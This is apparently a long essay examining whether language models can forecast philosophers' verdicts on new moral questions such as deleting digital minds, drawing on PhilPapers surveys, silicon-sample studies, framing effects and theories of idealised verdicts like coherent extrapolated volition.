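If she repeats herself 85% of the time, *s* is about 0.08. A predictor that always gives her settled view will therefore match only about 92% of her answers. If a model scored 97% on answers like these, researchers should suspect that its training data included the test answers.

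The ceiling is lower if slips cluster on hard questions. Suppose she always gives the same answer to 70% of questions and answers the other 30% as if by tossing a coin. She still repeats herself 85% of the time (70% plus half of 30%), but no predictor can now match more than 85% of her answers.

| How often she repeats an answer | Ceiling if she slips equally often on every question | Ceiling if she tosses a coin on some questions and never slips on the rest |
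|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97% | 95% |
| 85% | 92% | 85% |
| 75% | 85% | 75% |

In the kidney study, response stability already measures how often a person's answer matches their usual one, so no such conversion is needed. A predictor that always gave each person's usual answer would be right about 80% to 94% of the time, depending on the pair.

Noise matters less for a forecast about a whole profession, but it doesn't cancel out completely. If 70% of ethicists have the settled view that deletion is wrong, and everyone mistakenly gives the opposite answer 8% of the time, a survey will find only about 67% on that side, because more people slip out of the majority than into it. Surveys are therefore likely to understate majorities slightly.

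### Philosophers in 2009 and 2020

Noise can't explain changes that last for years. Bourget and Chalmers first ran the PhilPapers Survey in 2009, with 30 questions that they asked again in 2020. To compare the two surveys, they limited the 2020 answers to those from about 100 departments like the ones in the first survey. They calculated each view's "swing", the change in its share relative to the average share of the views on that question. On a question with two views, a swing of 5 points changes the gap between them by 10.

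The largest swing between 2009 and 2020 was 7.5 points away from invariantism, the view that the standard for counting as knowledge is the same in every conversation. Contextualism, the view that the standard varies, gained 5.1 points, and non-classical logic gained 6.7. The most popular answer changed on only two questions. In 2009, the most popular answers to these were that aesthetic value is objective and that moral judgments necessarily motivate people. In 2020, they were that aesthetic value is subjective and that moral judgments don't necessarily motivate people. A predictor that always gave the most popular answer from 2009 would therefore have been right about 28 of the 30 questions in 2020.

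Among philosophers who answered both surveys, most swings were below 2 points. Bourget and Chalmers think this tends to confirm the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds. But a swing is a net figure, so if a tenth of philosophers switched from realism to anti-realism and just as many switched the other way, the swing would be zero even though a fifth had changed their minds. Some of the change across departments also came from new people. Philosophers who answered both surveys moved away from the view that some knowledge doesn't depend on experience, while the rest of the profession moved towards it.

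Among people who answered both the 2009 and 2020 surveys, the largest shift was on the trolley problem, where they moved 5.9 points towards not diverting the trolley. Some of this shift may come from an order effect rather than a change of mind about killing one person to save five. The 2020 survey included the footbridge case, which the 2009 survey did not, and philosophers who saw that case first were less willing to divert the trolley. A model trained on both surveys could treat this effect of the questionnaire as a trend in moral opinion.

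### Generations and the defence of slavery

A society's verdict can also change without anyone changing their mind, as younger generations replace older ones. In *Is Utilitarian Sacrifice Becoming More Morally Permissible?*, Hannikainen, Machery and Cushman (2018) asked people about dilemmas in which someone can harm one person to save several. Younger people were more willing to accept the sacrifice. Age itself doesn't seem to explain this, because a group questioned again after eight years showed no overall change. But a more recent sample of people accepted the sacrifice more readily than an earlier sample of the same ages. This suggests that younger generations hold different views and may keep them.

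If so, a predictor trained on today's adults will become less accurate as they die, even if it remains right about each of them. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Hannikainen and colleagues had expected a change because societies were becoming more secular and people seemed less concerned about others' suffering. An atheist might welcome a change caused by the decline of religion, but few people would call one caused by a loss of empathy an improvement, and we can't tell from the dilemma judgments alone which cause was responsible.

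Over longer periods, a predictor that nobody updates could preserve terrible mistakes. In the *Politics*, Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature. He thought they could not deliberate properly for themselves and so were better off with a master. He also mentioned opponents who considered slavery unjust because it was founded on force.

Suppose someone had trained a verdict predictor on the judgments of educated Greeks in Aristotle's time. It would have forecast that most of them accepted slavery, and a survey would have confirmed the forecast. Changing the order or wording of the questions would probably have made little difference, because slavery was so familiar. Opponents would have appeared in the forecast as a small percentage, with no sign that they had the better argument.

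The predictor would also have extended the mistake to new cases. At a debate in Valladolid in 1550 over the Spanish conquest of the Americas, Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda used Aristotle's doctrine to defend Spanish rule over peoples Aristotle had never heard of. A model of Greek opinion might well have given the same answer. A predictor fixed in 2026 would judge every later kind of digital mind by what philosophers thought before they had encountered it.

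### When forecasts change verdicts

Once people consult a predictor, its forecasts can change the opinions it is supposed to forecast. If the company publishes the 70% figure, an undecided ethicist may defer to the majority. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies forecasts that influence their own outcomes. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

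Their simplest example is about a biased coin, but it also works for ethicists. Suppose that 60% of ethicists would call deletion wrong without a predictor, and that each point the forecast is above 50% adds 0.3 points to that share. A forecast of 60% then raises the share to 63%. Researchers retrain the model on the new survey, and its forecast of 63% raises the share to 63.9%. After a few more rounds, the forecast and the share both settle at about 64.3%. The forecast is now exactly right, but the share is more than four points higher than it would be without the model.

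The way researchers score the model can make this worse. If they compare its forecast with the survey share, the best forecast is 64.3%. If they instead score it on each ethicist's answer, and train it to minimise its error after its own influence has taken effect, the best forecast is 75%. That forecast is too high, because opinion moves only to 67.5%, but it still scores better because individual answers are easier to predict when opinion is more one-sided.

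The effect can be larger if people mistake a forecast for independent evidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people who each have some evidence about a question and also consult an AI that learns from all of them. When the AI repeats their opinions back to them, they count their own evidence twice and become more confident, and the AI learns that confidence too. In this model, a group of 100 people never settles on the truth, however much new evidence they collect, if each person and the AI give the other's opinion more than a tenth of the weight it would deserve as independent evidence.

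Evidence that this happens outside the model is mixed. The researchers analysed several hundred thousand ChatGPT conversations. After each of three new versions came out, the range of ideas in users' messages about morality, politics and religion began to narrow or narrowed faster. But over the whole period, the range narrowed among GPT-4 users and widened among users of the older GPT-3.5. The researchers call their evidence preliminary.

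Philosophers might resist the effect better than most people, since they would know that the predictor was repeating what they and their colleagues had said. But they are poor at guessing what their colleagues think, so many of them would still learn something from the forecast. On a subject as new as digital minds, they might also see the forecast before they had thought about the question themselves.

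Designers could instead try to forecast what ethicists would have said if the predictor had never existed. Carroll and colleagues consider eight ways for an AI to deal with changing preferences. One has a similar target, and others include following the preferences people start with or the ones they end up with. They conclude that each of the eight either risks encouraging undesirable influence or is so cautious that the AI can do nothing in many situations.

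A designer could approximate the forecast by keeping a panel of ethicists who never see the predictor's output. The predictor would not influence their answers, but the panelists would also miss any good argument that their colleagues had found by using it.

### Whether retraining follows improvement

The obvious way to keep up with changing opinion is to retrain the predictor on a new survey every year. A model retrained this way would have followed the decline of invariantism, and over the centuries it would have stopped predicting support for slavery.

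Suppose the share of ethicists who think it wrong to delete digital minds falls from 70% to 40% over five years, and a model that predicts their judgments is retrained on the new ones. The shift could have happened because engineers showed that the programs lack everything that makes animals able to suffer, or because the companies that own the programs paid for most of the conferences on the subject. The retrained model forecasts 40% in both cases, so retraining tracks philosophical improvement only when improvement is what changes ethicists' minds.

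The predictor's own influence is easier to correct. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later review of this research, retraining stabilizes as long as new training data contain little enough material from earlier models. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that, with suitable adjustments, retraining can recover factors that affect outcomes independently of the model, even when the model affects outcomes more than they do.

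The ethicists' example shows how this could work. When the forecast rose by 3 points, from 60% to 63%, the share rose by 0.9 points, from 63% to 63.9%. Dividing 0.9 by 3 gives the strength of the model's influence, 0.3, which designers can use to work back to the original 60%. The calculation assumes that nothing else changed opinion between the surveys. The 60% is also only what ethicists would have thought without the model, and they might be mistaken, just as the same method in Aristotle's Athens would have recovered the Athenians' support for slavery.

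Influence may also make people want more of what influenced them, and retraining can't fix that. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, so he will ask for conspiracy theories every time the designers update their record of his preferences.

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI that only keeps up with changing values still tends to reinforce the status quo. The paper uses language models trained on texts from each century, from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, to stand in for people of the time. It compares methods that follow each century's values with methods that extend past trends to anticipate later ones. In these exploratory tests, neither approach was best throughout. The tests measured progress by how close an AI's values came to those of later centuries, which assumes that later values are better. If a future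 century brought back slavery, an AI that had predicted this would score well.

For a model to follow only changes that improve judgments, its designers would need to know why people changed their minds. They could give some ethicists a technical report on the digital mind and others a company press release with no new information. If the ethicists who understood the report changed their views in the same direction, whatever they had thought before, they probably learned something from it. If those who read the press release changed their views just as much, its wording probably caused their change.

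Some causes would be harder to classify. Suppose that ethicists become more opposed to deleting the program after talking to it for a week. They may have learned something about it that they could not have learned from a report, or it may simply have charmed them. To know whether to retrain the predictor on the new verdicts, the designers would have to decide which had happened, and measuring how far opinion had moved would not settle this.

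## How well AI models predict philosophers' views

The argument's second premise is that models can predict experts' verdicts in new cases as well as familiar ones. Researchers usually test this by having a language model answer a survey as if it were a particular person. They repeat this for hundreds of people and compare the model's answers, known as a silicon sample, with the people's real answers. A silicon sample can do well on one comparison and badly on another, so its accuracy depends on which comparison researchers use.

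### What counts as accurate

Suppose that 60% of ethicists call an act wrong and 40% call it permissible. A model that answers "wrong" for every ethicist matches 60% of them but predicts no dissent. A second model answers "wrong" for a random 60% of ethicists and "permissible" for the rest. It reproduces the split exactly but matches only 52% of individuals on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Researchers who score models on individual answers will therefore prefer the first model. To do well on both measures, a model needs information that helps predict which view each ethicist holds.

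Averages can mislead in a similar way. If 60 people rate a claim at 100 and 40 people rate it at 0, the average is 60. A model that predicts 60 for everyone matches the average, even though nobody gave that rating.

A model can also predict the split on every question correctly but misrepresent which views philosophers hold together. Suppose a second question also splits 60–40, and exactly the same ethicists say yes to both. If a model draws the two answers independently, both splits will be correct, but 48% of its simulated ethicists (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) will say yes to one question and no to the other, which no real ethicist does.

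To catch this last kind of error, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured how far real respondents are from the most similar simulated one. A score of 1 means the simulated people resemble the real ones about as well as a second sample of real people would, and higher scores are worse. On two surveys of the American public, six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.37. Drawing each answer independently from the human percentages did better, scoring 1.16 on one survey and 1.25 on the other. A simple statistical model that also copied the correlations between pairs of questions scored 1.04 and 1.09. With more reasoning, or with larger models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, language models sometimes matched the independent draws, but none beat the statistical model that copied correlations.

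The comparison gives the simple methods an advantage, because Kumagae and Kaneko used the same people to fit and test them. But it suggests that designers who already have survey data on a question may not need a language model to summarise it. They would need one for questions nobody has surveyed.

### Simulating 277 philosophers

Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, ran the most direct test on professional philosophers. They collected the public profiles of 277 philosophers, along with the answers these philosophers had posted to the 100 questions of the PhilPapers Survey. They gave a model each philosopher's workplace, where and when they got their PhD, up to five areas of specialisation and up to eight other interests. They then asked the model to answer the questions as that philosopher, without giving it any of the person's writing or actual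 answers.

Shi and Haupt tested GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, three small open models, and a version of one of the small ones, Llama 3.1 8B, that they had trained on philosophers' answers. They put every answer on a scale from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept) and measured disagreement by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean answer. The variance is 0 if everyone agrees and 0.25 if half accept a view and half reject it. They also calculated how strongly each background fact, such as specialising in metaphysics, correlated with each view.

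| | Average variance per question | Strongest correlation between a background fact and a view |
|---|---|---|
| The 277 philosophers | 0.062 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on philosophers' answers | 0.028 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 0.93 |

Every model understated how much philosophers disagree, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest, but on ten questions it predicted the same answer for every philosopher. An AI that relied on those predictions would conclude that philosophers were unanimous on all ten.

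Some of this false consensus may come from how Shi and Haupt ran the models. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is, to zero, so each model always gave its most likely answer. If a model has correctly learned that 60% of philosophers with a certain profile accept a view, it will answer "accept" for all of them at this setting. The model's probabilities could still reflect the disagreement, and a designer might recover it by reading those probabilities directly or by sampling many answers. Shi and Haupt leave that test to future work.

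The same setting can exaggerate real differences between groups. Most philosophers of religion are theists and most other philosophers aren't, so a model that always gives the likeliest answer will predict theism for nearly all of the first group and atheism for nearly all of the second. But the models also exaggerated links that barely exist. On the biological view of personal identity, a person is a living organism and lasts as long as it does. In the predictions of four of the seven models, philosophers of biology were more likely than others to hold this view, by 43 percentage points on average, although the full PhilPapers Survey found no significant difference. Temperature is a less likely explanation here, because it could produce so large a gap only if the small real difference happened to give the two groups different majority views.

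The models seem to have predicted people's views partly from the words in their job descriptions. All seven predicted that specialists in ancient philosophy would be more likely than other philosophers to accept an Aristotelian account of practical reason, by 69 points on average. The actual difference in the full survey is 26 points. It was only 2 points in the sample of 277, but that figure is based on fewer than five specialists, so the survey figure is more reliable. A designer who asked such a model what philosophers of cognitive science think about deleting a digital mind might get an exaggerated picture of their views.

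### How much the profiles helped

Forecasts for individual philosophers were worst on the questions where personal conviction matters most. Shi and Haupt report the root mean square error, which is roughly the typical distance between the forecast and the real answer on the 0-to-1 scale. Averaged over the models, it was 0.49 for immortality, 0.45 for arguments for theism and 0.40 for capital punishment, compared with 0.11 for a question about other minds.

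A forecaster who knew the average answer to each question and gave it for every philosopher would have an error equal to the standard deviation of the philosophers' answers, about 0.04 for other minds and 0.41 for arguments for theism. The models did worse on both, though this forecaster has the unfair advantage of having seen the survey results. Someone who knew nothing could answer "agnostic" every time, which is coded as 0.5, and never be off by more than 0.5. Llama's error in philosophy of religion was 0.69. Claude Sonnet 4.5's error on the same questions was 0.19, so one model's failure isn't good evidence that another will fail.

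The models also failed to reproduce which views philosophers tend to hold together. For example, physicalists, who think that everything is physical, tend to be atheists. Shi and Haupt calculated the correlations between answers to every pair of questions, then compared each model's correlations with the philosophers'. The match was between 0.04 and 0.16, where 1 would be perfect. The models' disagreements also tended to cluster by topic, such as consciousness, while the strongest pattern among the philosophers spanned logic, metaphysics and philosophy of mind.

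This result is weaker evidence against the models than it appears. The philosophers answered only 19% of the questions on average. If they skipped questions at random, only about ten people would have answered both questions in a typical pair (277 × 0.19²), and a correlation based on ten people is mostly noise. The overlap was probably larger, because some people answer nearly everything. Still, even a perfect model could not have matched these human correlations closely.

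Shi and Haupt took 3,434 answers that 226 philosophers had given to the 2009 survey, paired each one with its opposite, and trained Llama to prefer the real answer. Training brought the model's overall pattern of strong and weak correlations much closer to the human one, reducing the measured mismatch by 60%. But variance also fell, from 0.042 to 0.028, and on 15 questions the trained model predicted the same answer for every philosopher.

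Its errors also shrank in the areas where they had been largest, from 0.69 to 0.32 in philosophy of religion and from 0.54 to 0.25 in applied ethics. That may be partly because it answered "agnostic" much more often after training, which lowers the error on controversial questions even if the model can't predict which philosophers hold which views. This was one small model with little training data, so a larger model trained on more data might avoid the trade-off.

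### GPT-3.5 as physicists and philosophers of science

An older experiment gave a more favorable result. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, used a survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science had rated 30 statements from 0 to 100. The statements, such as "Electrons exist", were about scientific realism, the view that science describes the world as it really is. GPT-3.5 then answered as each of the 535 people. For physicists, the prompt described their field, experience and type of work. For philosophers, it gave their self-reported position on realism.

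The model's average rating for a statement typically differed from the human average by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers, though the gap was over 20 points on the statements it predicted least accurately. Giving the model the philosophers' declared positions did not bring its averages closer to theirs. The model correctly predicted that physicists would be more realist than philosophers, but it predicted a difference of 2.3 points when the actual difference was 4.3.

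The model's ratings were much less spread out than the real ones, with a standard deviation 14.7 points smaller for physicists and 12.2 points smaller for philosophers. People's ratings were often spread evenly over the whole scale or piled up at one end, while the model's formed a bell curve. On a statement where people are spread evenly, a model that answered 50 every time would get the average exactly right. The simulated people also favoured either realism or its rival, instrumentalism, which treats theories as tools for making predictions, more consistently than real people did. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera acknowledge that the match for individuals was sometimes limited.

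They suggest that a judge would probably fail to tell the two populations apart, because the ranges of human and machine answers overlap. That seems too generous to the models, since almost any set of moderate answers will overlap with the answers of people who disagree widely. A judge who saw a few hundred answers to one statement could easily spot the bell curve in the machine answers.

GPT-3.5 is out of date, so its failures are weak evidence of what current models can do. But *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested recent frontier models on public opinion and again found moderately faithful averages with too little variance.

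More specialised training may help. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) describes simulated respondents built for personality questionnaires. Their traits correlate in the same direction, positive or negative, as people's do, and their reliability is broadly realistic, though they do less well on neuroticism. The paper recommends using them to try out questionnaires before a full study with people, but not as the only evidence for a conclusion.

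False consensus also appears when models talk to each other. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, simulated 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle, giving each simulated member one person's initial answer. The simulated groups reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups. About a fifth of the people never posted anything, while the models nearly always did, but the gap was about the same when Shao compared only groups with similar participation. Agreement among the models also didn't indicate whether they had solved the puzzle. A designer who simulated a panel of ethicists discussing the digital mind could easily mistake the panel's agreement for evidence that the arguments all supported one conclusion.

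### A model's own answers

Predicting philosophers' views is a different task from answering philosophical questions. David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, gave the 2020 PhilPapers questions to a range of models and recorded their own answers. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that the models often agreed with each other on questions where philosophers disagree. For example, they favoured vegetarianism or veganism, although eating meat was the most popular choice among philosophers. An earlier forum post, *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, also reports the answers of five models that were asked how they would respond if they had opinions.

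Neither exercise tested whether models can predict philosophers' views. A vegetarian can know that many philosophers think eating meat is fine, and a model that always answers "vegetarianism" might still correctly predict how philosophers split on the question. Agreement between models is also no evidence that philosophers agree, since companies train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways.

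A model's own answer may bias its forecasts. If its answer is that deleting the digital mind is wrong, it might overestimate how many ethicists would agree. Researchers could test for this by collecting several models' own answers along with their forecasts, then checking whether each model's forecasts err towards its own answers. If they do, averaging the forecasts of ten models won't remove the error, because the models mostly give the same answers.

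Some philosophers would rather have a model's own answers than its predictions of theirs. *Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* proposes putting thought experiments to models without expecting them to answer as people would. Irrelevant factors and misunderstandings affect human answers. Future models might avoid both, and their intuitions could then be better evidence than ours. In a test about free will, models understood determinism, the idea that earlier events determine everything, better than human participants did. But framing and question order strongly affected the models' answers, and the paper concludes that models are not yet a reliable source of intuitions.

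This proposal drops the second premise, so it no longer matters whether the model can predict ethicists' views, but we then need a reason to trust its verdicts. Judging a case properly requires understanding it, but understanding isn't enough, because two people who understand determinism perfectly can still disagree about whether it rules out free will.

### Models as experimental subjects

Psychologists have tested models on far more moral cases than philosophers have. In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's average ratings and found a correlation of 0.95. Another group later built Centaur by training a version of Llama on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. They said it could predict human behaviour in any experiment that can be expressed in ordinary language.

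Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the moral scenarios were too familiar. They changed a few words in 30 of them, altering the meaning but keeping the text similar. In one, a man cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him", which they changed to "to shave him". They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both versions to four models, including Centaur.

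On the original scenarios, the correlation between people's ratings and the models' was 0.97 to 0.99. On the reworded ones, it fell to between 0.46 and 0.64, with Centaur at 0.61, slightly below the general-purpose Llama model it was built from. When the wording changed, people's ratings moved by 2.2 points on average, Centaur's by 1.25 and GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.42. For example, people approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.6) and disapproved of one to release rightfully convicted prisoners (−1.35), but GPT-4o-mini rated both at about 3.8.

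Even on the original scenarios, GPT-4o-mini made some large errors despite the near-perfect correlation. People's ratings of someone who executes a squad of surrendering troops averaged −2.5 and varied a good deal, while the model gave −4 every time. A correlation only measures whether the model puts the scenarios in roughly the right order, so it can be close to 1 even if every rating is too extreme and the simulated participants all agree.

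Some of the new scenarios were absurd, such as one in which somebody closes an elevator door before "an elderly mosquito" can get in. People had no settled view on these scenarios, and a current model may well take account of details like the mosquito, since the models Schröder and colleagues used are now old. But their worry applies to newer models too. A model trained on thousands of discussions of a case can give the usual verdict without working out why people reach it. Its high score on familiar cases therefore doesn't show how well it would predict judgments about the digital mind, a case that shares many words with familiar ones about killing and property but differs from them in ways that may matter.

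Critics of simulated subjects also make more general arguments, which Schröder and colleagues summarise. Iris van Rooij and colleagues proved that it is computationally infeasible to use only observations of human behaviour to find a model that responds like a human to every possible input. Any model found this way must therefore fail on some inputs. The proof doesn't show how common these inputs are, or whether they include questions that a designer would ask. Another objection is that it is unclear how to extract a theory of the mind from Centaur. That is a problem for psychologists, who want explanations, but not for a designer who only wants forecasts.

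A third objection, which applies directly to verdict prediction, is that nobody can trust a simulated result before comparing it with real people's answers, and anyone who has surveyed real people no longer needs the simulation. A designer can partly avoid this problem by surveying people on only some of the questions. If ethicists answer 50 questions about digital minds and the model predicts those answers well, the designer can reasonably use its forecasts for similar questions the ethicists weren't asked. It is hard to say how similar the questions must be, since changing one letter of "shame" misled several models.

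### Negation, yes-or-no answers and the order of options

Wording and order affect both people's and models' verdicts on moral dilemmas, though often in different ways. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 dilemmas in which they had to agree or disagree with a proposal. In one version the proposal was that somebody should do something, such as override a patient's refusal of treatment, and in another it was that they should not. A model that disagrees with the first should normally agree with the second.

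Four small models agreed 24% of the time that the person should act, but disagreed 77% of the time that the person should not act, so they rejected each proposal in about three quarters of cases. Rejecting both is consistent if the act is allowed but not required, but when people read a sample of the models' explanations, they found that answer only once in 198. Commercial models were mostly steadier, but the models agreed with each other 73% of the time on the positive version and only 59% on the negative one. Reasoning before answering helped, and it cut sensitivity to framing by 57% in one pair of Grok models.

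Larger and newer models don't reliably solve the problem. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and a version of GPT-5.6, using 20 dilemmas. When a model answers "no", it may be rejecting the act, or it may favour the word "no" or the option printed in that position. To separate these possibilities, Huang asked both whether the model approved of an act and whether it opposed it, varied the order of the options, and in some trials replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B.

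With reasoning switched off and "yes" printed first, as is usual, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" at least 91% of the time, both when asked if it approved and when asked if it opposed. Most of this bias came from the word "no" itself, and the rest came from its position. GPT-5.6 looked almost unbiased on the same test. But when the answer options were letters instead of words, it tended to affirm whatever the question asked, whether that was approving or opposing. An auditor who only reversed the yes-or-no question would have missed this tendency.

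The models seemed to have fairly stable underlying views. When they rated each course of action on a numerical scale, their ratings changed little with the wording. When they wrote their decisions in their own words and another model recorded them, the results mostly agreed with those ratings (the median correlation was 0.87). So yes-or-no questions are a poor way to find out a model's moral opinion.

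Averaging over formats is another common remedy, but it can create a view that was absent from the model's answers in every format. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song et al., 2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, for many pairs of wrongs that violated different moral principles, such as fairness and loyalty. It used six sets of stories and repeated the questions with the two wrongs in the opposite order. If a model weighs the principles consistently, its answers should rank them, and swapping the order of the wrongs shouldn't change that ranking. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the swap changed the ranking or the way the answers failed to form one.

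When Wasson and colleagues averaged all the answers, four of the five models appeared to share a sensible ranking similar to most people's, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. But for three of those four models, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking from any of the separate sets. The models had to answer without reasoning first, which probably made them less consistent. Huang's results suggest that averaging is safe when each format gives roughly the same answer with some noise. A designer can check that before averaging.

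All three experiments measured models' own judgments. Predicting ethicists' verdicts is harder, because the forecast must change with the wording exactly when ethicists would change their verdicts. Philosophers' answers to the trolley cases shift with the order of the cases, so the forecast should too. A model fails at this if its answer never changes, or if it changes when philosophers' answers wouldn't.

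That is a problem for the stability check on the digital mind, which relies on forecasts for a thousand descriptions of the deletion. If the forecast changes when "delete" is replaced with "kill", the ethicists might be sensitive to the word, or only the model might be. It is just as possible that the forecast stays the same when the ethicists' answers would change, since the models in the beard and prisoner cases gave the same answers where people changed their minds. Before trusting the thousand forecasts, the designer would have to put perhaps twenty of the descriptions to real ethicists and check that their answers and the forecasts change together.

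### Questions nobody has answered yet

The second premise is about new cases, and a case can be new in several ways. Shi and Haupt tested models on particular philosophers, but the questions and overall results of the 2020 survey had been public for years. The models may well have been trained on them, so a good forecast of the overall split could be partly recall. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera avoided this by using a model released before the survey they were trying to predict. The survey's answers were new to the model, but its training data already covered the debate about whether electrons exist. Schröder and colleagues came closer to new cases by changing what familiar stories meant, and the models' forecasts got much worse on the changed stories.

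None of these experiments asked a model to forecast what philosophers would say about a question they had never discussed. The newest models that Shi and Haupt used, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind the best of late 2026. A stronger model could plausibly do better by reasoning from views that philosophers have already expressed. For example, if it knew which ethicists think both that a program can be conscious and that consciousness gives a being a claim to go on existing, it could work out how many would object to deleting the digital mind. But it would need to know how people's views fit together, and the models in these experiments did badly at this in every test that measured it.

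A fair test would not be very expensive. Researchers could write fifty new cases about digital minds, record a model's forecasts before anyone else had seen the cases, and then survey a hundred ethicists. If 70% of all ethicists held a particular view, a random sample of 100 would typically be off by 4.6 percentage points (the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100), so researchers could tell excellent forecasts from decent ones over fifty cases but not from a single case. They should also score a simple baseline, such as assuming that ethicists will judge each digital mind as they judge an animal with similar abilities. They would need to write new cases for every later model, because it may have been trained on the earlier results once those were online.

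## Predicting what philosophers would conclude after more reflection

A model that passed such a test would still repeat any mistakes philosophers make. The most promising fix is to have the model predict idealised verdicts, meaning what philosophers would conclude with more information, more time and less bias. *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* raises a similar worry about present opinion and argues that AI developers should avoid locking in the moral views of anyone alive today.

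### The parts of an idealised verdict

An idealised verdict depends on a person, a starting state and an improvement procedure. Write

V(*q*, *p*, *s*, *r*)

for the answer that person *p* would give to question *q* after starting in state *s* and going through procedure *r*. The starting state is what she knows, believes and values at the outset. The procedure covers everything that happens next, such as which facts she learns, which arguments she hears and in what order, whom she talks to and when she stops.

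If the procedure is to do nothing, V is her answer to an ordinary survey. If the procedure is to keep thinking until nothing more would change her mind, V exists only if she would eventually reach that point.

Most statements of the idea are less explicit. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, for example, defines the value of a possible world as how good its author would judge that world to be after an idealised process of reflection. The definition specifies who judges, but it doesn't describe the process beyond calling it "idealised".

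### Ideal observers and ideal advisers

Philosophers used idealised verdicts to analyse morality long before anyone wanted to build them into AI. In 1952, Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. His observer knows every non-moral fact, imagines every situation vividly, has no stake in the outcome and no special attachment to anyone, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth hoped that any two people who acquired these qualities would react the same way. Richard Brandt objected a few years later that they could still react differently.

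In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls set aside judgments that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. He called the rest considered judgments, and reflective equilibrium starts from them. Rawls declined to speculate about whether everyone would reach the same equilibrium.

David Lewis and Michael Smith applied the idea to what people value. Lewis (1989) held that something is a value if we would want to desire it after imagining it as fully as possible. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that you have reason to do what a fully rational version of you would want you to do in your actual situation. That may differ from what the fully rational version would do. For example, a furious squash player who has just lost should perhaps leave the court quickly, although a fully rational version of him would feel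 no urge to hit his opponent and would stay to shake hands. Michael Smith also thought that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires, and that if they wouldn't, there are no such reasons.

These theories appealed to AI researchers because they don't require anyone to write down what is valuable. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argued that human values are complex and hard to specify, and recommended such theories as a promising basis for machine ethics. The general strategy, called indirect normativity, is to specify an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*).

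### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known version comes from the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred has chosen box A, but there is a sense in which he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. An AI would work out everyone's volition by extrapolating how people would change under four improvements:

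1. They know more, as Fred would if he knew where the diamond was.
2. They think faster, and so notice better ways of getting what they want.
3. They are more like the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing, his extrapolated self gives up the wish.
4. They have "grown up farther together", arguing with and influencing each other instead of reflecting alone.

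The AI then looks for strong agreement among the results. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also describes three reasons for caution, which are spread (how unpredictable the extrapolation becomes), muddle (how far a person's wishes contradict each other) and distance (how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today). If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI should stop or call a programmer rather than guess.

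Yudkowsky thought it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, the AI should stop people from destroying cheesecakes but shouldn't fill our lives with them. By the same reasoning, an objection the company can't understand might be reason enough to hold off deleting digital minds, but a demand it can't understand wouldn't be reason enough to build a trillion of them. In the same essay, however, he moved these rules out of the AI's starting design because they could make that design too hard to change.

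He called the whole procedure an "initial dynamic", meaning that one of its first tasks is to work out what procedure people would prefer and, if necessary, replace itself with that one. It also extrapolates all of humanity, so someone who wants to use it to repair the verdict predictor must explain why it should extrapolate philosophers instead.

### Christiano's formal definition

Yudkowsky left the extrapolation itself as "something complicated". The AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to define it exactly. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, does not consider the result an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but believes it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. It works roughly as follows:

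1. Researchers record a great deal of data about one person, such as brain scans.
2. They define the person mathematically, as the simplest model that fits the data.
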